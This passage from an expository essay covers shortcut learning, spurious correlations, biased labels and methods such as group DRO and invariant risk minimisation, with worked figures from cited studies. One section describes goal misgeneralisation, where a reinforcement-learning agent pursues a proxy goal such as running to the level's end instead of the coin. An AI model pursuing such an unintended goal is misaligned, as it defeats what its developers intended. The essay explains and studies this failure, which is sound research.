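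The background and the reading of the bird disagree in 14% of photographs. The background is right in 9.5% of all photographs (0.95 × 0.10), and the reading of the bird is right in the other 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The classifier with the fewest errors therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, so it always gives the answer that the background suggests.

| Test photographs | Accuracy when following the background | Accuracy when following the bird |
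|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| Every bird on the wrong background | 0% | 90% |

A learned rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut, and researchers call the correlation behind it spurious. This shortcut is not overfitting, because it doesn't depend on the accidents of a particular sample and works as well on new photographs from the same source as on the training set. More photographs from that source would only confirm the shortcut's score of 95 against the intended rule's 90, and a test set from that source would rank the shortcut higher. The system responded correctly to the data, but the engineer mistakenly equated low error on those photographs with following the intended rule.

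Real networks seldom fail this completely, partly because some birds are easier to identify than others. Suppose the bird is clear in half of the photographs, where identifying it by its appearance works 99% of the time, and murky in the other half, where this works 81% of the time. The average is still 90%. A classifier that can tell clear photographs from murky ones now does best by using the bird in the clear ones and the background in the murky ones. It scores 97% on the original mix, 74.5% with random backgrounds and 49.5% with reversed ones.

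Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, ran experiments of this kind on three image datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. They added a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 picture, blended strongly into the corner. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. In a clean version of each dataset, the cue gave no information about the answer. In the skewed versions, they replaced either 15 in every 16 images or 127 in every 128 with images in which the cue matched the answer. They tested every network on clean images. The error rates for ResNet-18, a standard image network, were as follows.

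| Dataset and cue | Clean training data | 15 in 16 skewed | 127 in 128 skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, digit in corner | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| Waterbirds, background | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| CelebA, gender | 5.9% | 11.3% | 19.4% |

The middle figure for Waterbirds is higher than the accuracy of the two cues would suggest. The background matched the bird in about 97% of training images (15/16, plus half of the remaining 1/16), while a network trained on clean data classified the bird correctly about 98% of the time. If all the birds had been equally easy to classify, the best classifier would have relied on the bird and kept an error rate near 2%. Harder photographs may account for some of the increase. Networks may also rely on some cues more than those cues' accuracy justifies.

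### Why training favours easy cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested that possibility by separating a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial examples with two hidden features, so that they could calculate how much the best classifier would use each. The intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input, in some experiments by a factor of 64. They measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

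Linear models stayed close to the best classifier. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. When the shortcut was available enough, networks favoured it even though it was less predictive than the intended feature. The researchers then used the colours of a circle and a square in an image as the two features. ResNet-18 favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. This may partly explain why networks learn backgrounds, which usually take up more pixels than the object in front of them.

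Training may bias a network towards a strong, simple signal because using it reduces the loss a lot for a small change in the parameters. Once the network gets most examples right with that signal, little loss remains to drive it towards a harder cue. This cannot be the whole explanation, because linear models also learn strong signals first but showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks are sensitive to availability when they use a common type of nonlinear unit, but not when their units are linear. They conclude that nonlinear architectures inevitably produce shortcut bias, but the proof relies on several approximations and does not cover deep networks.

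The preference for simple rules that helps large networks generalise can also lead them to shortcuts. Networks trained on ImageNet, for example, classify mainly by texture, whereas people classify solid objects by shape. Texture works for most photographs, but Hermann and colleagues note that it may fail for a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes how to find out which cue a network has adopted by training it on images where several cues all predict the label, then testing it on images where the cues predict different labels. The paper also warns that the simplest cue for some tasks may be a protected attribute such as gender or skin colour.

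A correlation in a dataset does not always become a shortcut, so finding one does not show that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They identified ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels, such as negative words in the second sentence. They had a separate language model edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, then measured whether the tested model's prediction shifted. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten.

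### Cues that people cannot see

Digital photographs contain faint traces of the camera, its settings and the software that compressed the file. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated whether image networks use these traces to recognise objects. They measured the association between compression settings and object classes in ImageNet on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

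To isolate the cause, the researchers recompressed the smaller version with 22 combinations of settings and randomly assigned one combination to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's combination and gave the rest a random one. When the share is 100%, the trace alone narrows 1,000 classes down to about 45. The researchers then trained a network at each level. On the original test images, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but strong ones did. On test images recompressed in the same pattern as the training set, accuracy rose with the correlation, so someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the network was getting better at recognising objects.

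The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and the make of the camera. Another experiment used natural correlations in captioned images from the web, where photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images, with associations between camera data and topic of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The stronger the association in a set, the worse the network trained on it was at recognising objects.

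Whether a low-level trace is a shortcut depends on the intended rule. Networks that were more sensitive to compression were also better at telling AI-generated images from photographs, a task for which such traces are legitimate evidence.

### What happens to the intended cue

A network that takes a shortcut may still have the information it needs for the intended rule. In the experiments with birds, digits and faces, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six successive blocks of layers and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean images and others from skewed ones.

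In one hybrid, the first five blocks were trained on skewed images and only the last block, a single layer, was trained on clean ones. At the stronger level of skew, this removed 67% to 88% of the errors that the skew had added, depending on the dataset and architecture. The first five blocks must therefore still have passed on most of what the last layer needed to recognise the bird. The reverse hybrid, with five blocks trained on clean images and a last layer trained on skewed ones, made almost none of the added errors on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and up to about a sixth of them on CelebA.

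The shortcut thus depends on both the earlier blocks, which make the misleading cue easy to use, and the later ones, especially the last layer, which stop using the intended cue. Networks encoded the digit in earlier blocks than they did gender. Still, the results suggest that a network trained on biased data learns more than the shortcut, and some methods for reducing shortcuts make use of this.

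### Cases missing from the sample

In the first bird example, 5% of the photographs showed a bird on the wrong background. If there had been no such photographs, and every bird had been easy to recognise, "judge by the bird" and "judge by the background" would have given the same answer on every training example. The choice between them would then have depended on the learner's inductive bias. Sampling bias, in which some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the dataset, often leaves such gaps. A gap is not always harmful. If the same signs of creditworthiness hold in the city and the country, a bank may learn a good rule for both from its city files alone.

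An early experiment on how networks fill such gaps used a distinction from psychology between rule-based and exemplar-based learners. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled "fep", and then has to label a green circle. A rule-based learner uses as few features as possible. Colour alone explains all three labels, so this learner answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner compares the new case with stored ones on every feature. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one fep, so this learner is undecided. Without the purple circle in the training set, both learners would have answered "dax".

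*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) tested this on film reviews. A small network had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". The test reviews all contained the word and were all of one kind (say, positive). A network that had never seen "film" in training classified 84% of these correctly. When the training set also included negative reviews with the word, accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below chance. The added reviews were all labelled correctly, and the rule that gave 84% accuracy would have fitted them too.

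The same thing happened with faces in CelebA, where blond men are scarce. The researchers left blond men out of training altogether, and a network trained to classify people as male or not then classified about 60% of them correctly. When the researchers also removed blond women from the training set, accuracy on blond men rose to 75%. In a control experiment, the training set had the same overall correlation between the two features but included some examples of the missing combination. The harm disappeared, so it had come from the missing combination and not simply from the strength of the correlation.

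Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that standard networks tend to generalise from exemplars. They used "rule-based" to mean only relying on few features, so their finding does not show that networks cannot follow rules in the philosophical sense. Relying on exemplars is not always a defect either, because a rule with exceptions requires some attention to individual cases.

Robot control provides a more recent example with much larger models. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations, combines datasets from many separate sources. Each dataset tends to cover only a few viewpoints, scenes and tasks, which overlap little with those in the others. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three instead went to pick up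 a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection.

Their analysis shows how separate datasets can create a correlation that none of them contains. Suppose two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that within each one the viewpoint is independent of the task. Let C be the sum of four entropies, those of the viewpoints and of the tasks in each dataset, measured in bits. Then the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task in the combined data, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

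4/(C + 4).

If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint then still identifies which dataset an example came from, but not its task.

Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a large robot-control model, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot's success rate was only 0.2, and it often performed the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The success rate on the swapped pairings rose to 0.75, and the human assessors no longer saw any sign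 of the shortcut. None of the new demonstrations showed a swapped pairing, so this experiment, though small, shows that a model can learn the intended rule even when its training data omits some of the cases the rule covers.

More variety does not help if each variation is tied to a single task. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

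### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and here too a finite set of situations can fit more than one rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

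Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent remains capable in the new conditions but gets little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. Their formal definition also requires that its behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is carrying out an arbitrary policy. They argue that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

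An agent can often succeed without having learned the intended goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could plausibly come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive rather than from having partly learned the right goal. An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin on its way.

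Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them everywhere. But in the bird example, 5% of photographs with the wrong background were not enough, because even the best judgment based on the bird itself was wrong 10% of the time, whereas an agent can see the coin clearly. "Get the coin" works in nearly every level, so even rare levels where "go right" fails count against that rule.

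Exceptions do not always work so well. When the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the result reflects its inductive bias.

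*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that the problem persists under standard training on randomly varied grid worlds. It also proves that an agent can have the wrong goal and still come close to the highest possible average reward. This is possible because situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one add little to the average if they are rare. Training that instead minimises the worst expected shortfall was more robust, but not completely reliable.

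### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a company wants to hire everyone who scores at least 60 on a fair test of job skills. It has records of 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups, and half of each group scored 60 or more. The reviewers applied that pass mark to the first group but required 65 from the second, so they rejected 100 of the second group's 500 qualified applicants, or 20%.

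A system trained on the reviewers' decisions will learn two pass marks. More records would only help it learn the second mark more precisely. If the same reviewers label the test set, this system scores 100%, while a system that follows the intended rule scores 95%, because it disagrees with them about 100 of the 2,000 applicants. An engineer who chose by test score would pick the biased system. Deleting the column that records each applicant's group may not help, since other details, such as the school a person attended, can reveal it.

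The outcome could be different if the reviewers had rejected the 20% at random. Each qualified member of the second group would then have had an 80% chance of acceptance, so a system that outputs the more likely decision would accept all of them. Such a system can follow the intended rule despite random errors, even when the errors affect only one group. But many systems rank applicants by their estimated chance of acceptance. They would put all the qualified members of the first group, at 100%, ahead of those in the second, at 80%, so if the company had 500 places, the second group would get none.

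The company could check the labels against how well the people it hired later performed in the job, but it has no performance data for the people it rejected. The biased labels have therefore also made the sample incomplete.

With real data it is often hard to tell biased labels from a misleading cue. Ravuru and Srivastava examined CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels, six of which included words for identities such as religions or ethnic groups. Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on these patterns. BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly on average, but only 59% in the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label. The correlation might exist because abusive comments mention these groups more often, in which case the labels could all be correct, or because labellers were quicker to call a comment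 toxic when it mentioned such a group.

The same question arises for data that developers use to train language models to give answers people prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers, for patterns that predicted the verdict. Headings predicted it in the section on factual accuracy, and an instructive opening phrase did so in the section on mathematics. They did not test whether any model relied on these patterns. If good answers merely tend to have headings, the headings are a misleading cue, and a wider range of examples could weaken the correlation. If the headings themselves influenced the verdicts, further verdicts from the same people would repeat the error. Someone has to judge a sample of the answers again by the intended standard to find out which explanation is correct.

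## How far these defects can be controlled

Engineers need different kinds of information to remedy each of these defects. They can reduce sampling error by collecting more cases from the same source. To remove a shortcut, they need some knowledge of which cue is misleading, and to correct biased labels, they need a standard from outside the dataset.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose an engineer tests a finished model on n independent cases that come from the same distribution as future cases and played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the measured error rate differs from the true one by t or more with probability at most

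2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true in-distribution error, at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for a network with billions of parameters as well as for a list of three conditions. A held-out test can therefore reveal overfitting even if nobody understands how the network generalises.

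For rare failures, it is more useful to calculate the chance that a test finds none. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Testing 3,000 cases without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

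The guarantee weakens if the engineer uses the test set to choose between models. If she tests 1,000 models and reports the best score, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the margin for 10,000 cases grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Engineers usually avoid this by choosing between models on a separate validation set and using the test set once, at the end.

Wrong labels in the test set also distort the measured error, but predictably if they are random. If a tenth of the yes/no labels are randomly flipped, a model with a true error of 5% will have a measured error of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. Anyone who knows the noise rate can calculate the true error from the measured one: (0.14 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 5%. Finding the noise rate requires careful relabelling of a sample.

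None of these figures covers out-of-distribution cases, so they offer no protection against shortcuts such as judging birds by their backgrounds.

### Regularisation and repeated labels

One common form of regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared weights. Training then makes a weight larger only if this lowers the original loss by more than it raises the penalty. Another form, early stopping, halts training when the error on validation data starts to rise.

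In the earlier regression example with 98 inputs and 100 examples, noise added 98s² to the error. If the signal is as strong as the noise (r² = s²), the best choice of λ reduces the total excess error to about 0.6s², compared with 1.0s² for always predicting zero. The best λ depends on the ratio of signal to noise, which engineers rarely know, so they try several values and keep the one with the lowest validation error.

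Repetition reduces random label noise. If three clerks label each form and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Repetition therefore does not help against a prejudice that all three share.

More data, penalties and repeated labels can make sampling error small, though this is harder for rare cases. Scarcity also makes shortcuts more likely. A handful of speedboat photographs, for instance, may all show the sea, so a network could learn to recognise the sea instead of the boat. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions of two networks, one trained on a balanced dataset and the other on a version with few examples of some classes. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare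 ones. Agreement with the balanced network is only a proxy for using the right cue, but shortcuts are a plausible explanation for the difference.

### Balancing the groups

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to make its average loss on the training examples as low as possible. The model can still rely on shortcuts because the examples where they fail are rare. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups by label and misleading cue, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, has four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land.

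The simplest remedy is to reweight the examples. Suppose 500 of 10,000 bird photographs have the wrong background. If each of these counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph, the two groups carry equal weight, and the background is right only half the time in the weighted data. A classifier that uses the bird then has the lowest weighted loss. However, reweighting reduces precision to about that of 1,900 equally weighted photographs, and it requires knowing which 500 photographs have the wrong background.

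Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes what training minimises. Let R_g(h) be the average loss of rule h in group g. Group DRO looks for the rule that minimises

max over g of R_g(h).

If the loss is the error rate, judging by the background has a maximum group loss of 100%, since it fails on every bird with the wrong background. Judging by the bird has a maximum of 10% in the earlier example, so group DRO favors the intended rule even though it makes more errors on average. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network on the weighted loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that group DRO generally corrects more than retraining only the last layer, but takes longer to train.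 In one test on artificial images, it fixed about half of the minority cases and lost some accuracy on the majority.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The engineer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer to held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. This can work because the earlier layers often still encode the intended cue, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments indicated.

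Some researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for their initial suspicion that this benefit came from the geometry of the network's features. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples, from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. The benefit thus comes mainly from the engineer's knowledge of the groups, or from a procedure that happens to balance them.

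### Results with full, partial and no group labels

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, including their own, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

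| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

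The gains on the image datasets are large, but average accuracy falls somewhat. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered it from 97.3% to 92.7%. The gains on CivilComments are much smaller, perhaps partly because some of its toxicity labels may be biased, and balancing groups would not correct those labels.

Language tasks show a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most training pairs where it does, the two sentences share many words, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. On an out-of-distribution test, accuracy was 62.4% after standard training, 72.5% with group DRO, and 75.6% with their method, which mixes the internal representations of typical examples with those of atypical examples that have the same label. In-distribution accuracy was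 between 84% and 85% in all three cases. Larger models did better under standard training. The highest accuracy was 78.9%, for a model with 3 billion parameters, and the new method raised this to 84.5%.

Several methods described as working without group labels in the training set still need them in the validation set, where engineers use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% for Just Train Twice with validation group labels and 40.6% without them. The second figure is lower than that of standard training in the table above.

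Label noise creates another difficulty for methods that give more weight to examples with high loss, because they pick out mislabelled birds as well as birds on the wrong background. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER's fell only to 85.3%. POTER weights training images by their features rather than their loss. It gives more weight to those that resemble images with the same label in a small reference set of validation images from the minority groups. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference set's waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. The reference set has to be representative, and its labels were clean in these experiments.

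Often nobody knows all the groups that matter. Suppose three groups are equally common, and one rule has error rates of 10%, 20% and 10% on them, while another has 15%, 15% and 40%. Standard training selects the first rule because its average error rate is lower, 13% against 23%. If the third group is missing from the list, group DRO selects the second rule because its highest error rate among the listed groups is 15%, against 20% for the first. The third group's error rate is then 40% instead of 10%.

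Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that omitting a group can do this kind of harm, but not that it always will. On CivilComments, where the engineer knew about only one identity category, group DRO still scored 62.9% to 66.7% in the worst group overall, against 48.0% for standard training. But on a registry of heart patients, standard training scored 91.1% in the worst group, while eight other methods, tuned only on age groups, scored below 60%.

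Gourabathina and colleagues propose a correction that needs no group labels. It finds held-out examples to which the network gives the right label a low probability, identifies the few directions in which their features vary most, and adjusts the last layer only along those directions. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 57.6% to 82.8%. The method assumes that low confidence marks neglected groups and that the failures are concentrated in a few directions. Mislabelled examples also get low confidence, so they could distort the correction.

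### Comparing several environments

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It aims to learn a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, so that predictions rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

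*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two yes/no features. Feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Feature 2 agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, or 85% in the pooled data. Standard training relies on feature 2 because it is more accurate overall. Invariant risk minimisation uses feature 1 instead, because feature 2's accuracy differs between environments.

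To test this, they used images in which a digit's shape was the stable feature and its colour the unstable one, then reversed the correlation between colour and label in the test set. Standard training scored 14.5%, invariant risk minimisation 66.4%, and a model given only shape 72.1%. Results on larger networks have been less impressive, and Lin and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the problem to overfitting.

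The misleading features must shift between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the size of this shift with a parameter γ (gamma). When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. In a simplified model with Gaussian variables, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(Eγ²), where E is the number of environments, so the total is proportional to 1/γ². Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter, while adding environments without changing γ leaves it the same. This assumes that every misleading feature varies across at least some of the environments.

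Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data contain enough information, but no efficient algorithm can extract it if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and the assumption is unproven, but they suggest that the right data may not always be enough.

### Why the examples alone cannot identify a shortcut

When two cues agree in every available example, as in the case of the missing bird photographs, the learner's inductive bias alone determines which one it follows. If nothing else is known about the task, better algorithms and more data of the same kind don't help, because the dataset would be identical whichever cue the designers intended. The bias may favour the intended cue, but nobody can confirm this from the dataset.

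Lin and colleagues prove a stronger result, which holds even when the cues sometimes disagree. If their environments are pooled without recording which example came from which, the data could equally have come from a process in which feature 2 is the stable one. In that process, feature 2 agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while feature 1 agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Every combination of features and label would be exactly as common in the pooled data. Lin and colleagues also built this mirror-image dataset, with colour as the stable feature. A method that tries to infer the environments from the pooled data scored 67.2% on the original version and 17.8% on the mirror image. Invariant risk minimisation, which had the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

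Methods that need no group labels succeed by relying on an assumption about shortcuts, such as that a network learns them first. The assumption may well be true on the standard benchmarks, but researchers should state it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that the methods it covers for learning stable features need either known environments or transformations known to leave the relevant content unchanged. Other information, such as the time or place of each observation, can serve instead, but according to *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), nobody can verify that it meets the necessary conditions without further assumptions.

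### Counterfactual examples

An engineer can also supply the difference by editing the data. For each photograph of a duck on a lake, she adds a copy with the duck on grass and keeps the label "waterbird". If she does this for the whole dataset, the background matches the label in exactly half of the images and no longer carries information about it. Language researchers do the same by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in sentences where the right answer doesn't depend on them. The method works because each edit contains a human judgement about what the intended rule ignores, so it is limited to cues that people have noticed.

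*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of what to edit. The procedure finds the image regions whose removal would push a network's prediction towards a competing class, such as from "goose" to "coot". It blurs or fills them in and adds the altered image to the training data under the original label, so that the network has to use the remaining evidence. The paper reports gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

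Masking the region a network relies on may stop it from depending on a single cue. But in an image of a goose on a lake, that region could be either the goose or the lake, and masking the goose would teach the network to use the lake. How well the procedure separates shortcuts from intended cues therefore depends on its filter, which is meant to preserve the meaning of the image.

### Correcting biased labels

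Suppose a bank's intended rule is to lend to whoever will repay, and its files show that loan officers approved 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The officers may have applied the rule to everyone, and a smaller share of the second group would have repaid. Or the groups may have been equally creditworthy, and the officers were stricter with the second. The files could be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them alone can determine which labels are wrong.

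Comparing environments doesn't help if the officers in every branch had the same prejudice, because the biased pattern then appears in all of them. The bank could require equal approval rates for the two groups, but that standard would come from outside the files, and it would fit the intended rule only if the groups are in fact equally creditworthy.

Repayment records are a better standard, but the bank has none for the people it rejected. It could lend to a random 300 of the applicants it would normally reject in each group and see who repays. By Hoeffding's inequality, the repayment rate in each sample would be within about eight percentage points of the true rate for such applicants, at 95% confidence. The bank would have to accept some defaults to learn this. If the rate were much higher in the second group, the bank would have evidence that it had held that group to a stricter standard,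 and could correct its labels or its threshold.

An outside standard can also have faults. Repayment, for example, depends partly on the interest rate the bank charges, so if officers charged one group more, the repayment records would reflect that. In other tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, there is no later event to check against, and people first have to agree on what the label should mean.

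### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a clean test set may not show which rule a model has learned. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found that, in many applications, one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They called this problem underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images. Models that screened retinal photographs for disease showed similar differences on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

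Underspecification occurs when models that have learned different rules fit the training data and also score equally well on the test data. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of in-distribution cases if they make errors on different cases, and their test scores don't limit how much they can disagree outside that distribution.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on small selections from larger datasets. Models trained on different 10% selections of the Waterbirds dataset had similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Selecting data with a weaker misleading correlation did not reliably make a model more robust, so an engineer can't certify a model just by inspecting its training data.

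Developers can reduce these defects by testing equally accurate models on the differences that matter in use, such as new cameras, rare groups and swapped backgrounds, and choosing among them based on the results. These tests depend on what people know about the application, so a model can pass them all and still differ from the intended rule in a way nobody thought to test.

### Are the defects "fully controllable"?

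Calling these defects fully controllable could mean that engineers can eliminate them, bound the resulting errors under stated assumptions, or detect and correct those errors during use.

These defects can be eliminated in small, closed domains. If a loan form has only 1,024 possible versions, experts can label every one, and a program can look up the answers. In the modular addition example, researchers could also inspect the trained network and see that it used a general method. Random label noise shrinks quickly with repeated labelling, and some of the remaining benchmark errors may come from wrong labels, which Waterbirds is known to contain. However, most useful systems work in open domains, where nobody can list every case or fully state the intended rule. The best worst-group accuracy in the table above is 90.9%, on a benchmark with one known shortcut that researchers have studied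 for years. It is therefore too much to claim that these defects can be eliminated in image recognition or question answering.

The case for bounds is much stronger, because Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem and needs no assumptions about the model. It can also cover some changes of distribution. For example, if an engineer tests a system on 10,000 cases from each of four groups, then with 95% confidence all four measured error rates are within 1.6 points of the true ones. However the proportions of the groups change in use, the overall error can't exceed the highest of the four true rates.

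However, this holds only if the list of groups is complete and the mix of cases within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority groups of Waterbirds between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. A bound depends on its assumptions, and test data cannot show that future cases will satisfy them. An engineer may be right to say "at most 2% errors on forms like last year's", but a customer who overlooks the condition may wrongly assume that the limit also covers different forms.

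Detecting and correcting errors while a system is in use requires less foresight, because nobody has to list every shortcut in advance if people review a sample of the system's decisions, notice failures and retrain it. With last-layer retraining, a correction can take little computation once someone has labelled the right examples. The main drawbacks are delay and the need for reliable feedback. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one in 1,000 of them is wrong in some new way, and reviewers check a random 100 a day. The reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error within 30 days, by which time the system has made about 300. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for prescribing drugs.

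Feedback can also be missing, as with rejected loan applicants, or biased in the same way as the training labels. Reviewers cannot see some misleading cues, such as traces of a camera's compression settings, and will notice them only through the errors they cause. Engineers can realistically use feedback to control defects when errors are visible and reversible and someone has the authority to correct them. Otherwise, they have to rely more on bounds and the assumptions behind them.

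## Carrying a rule beyond the training range

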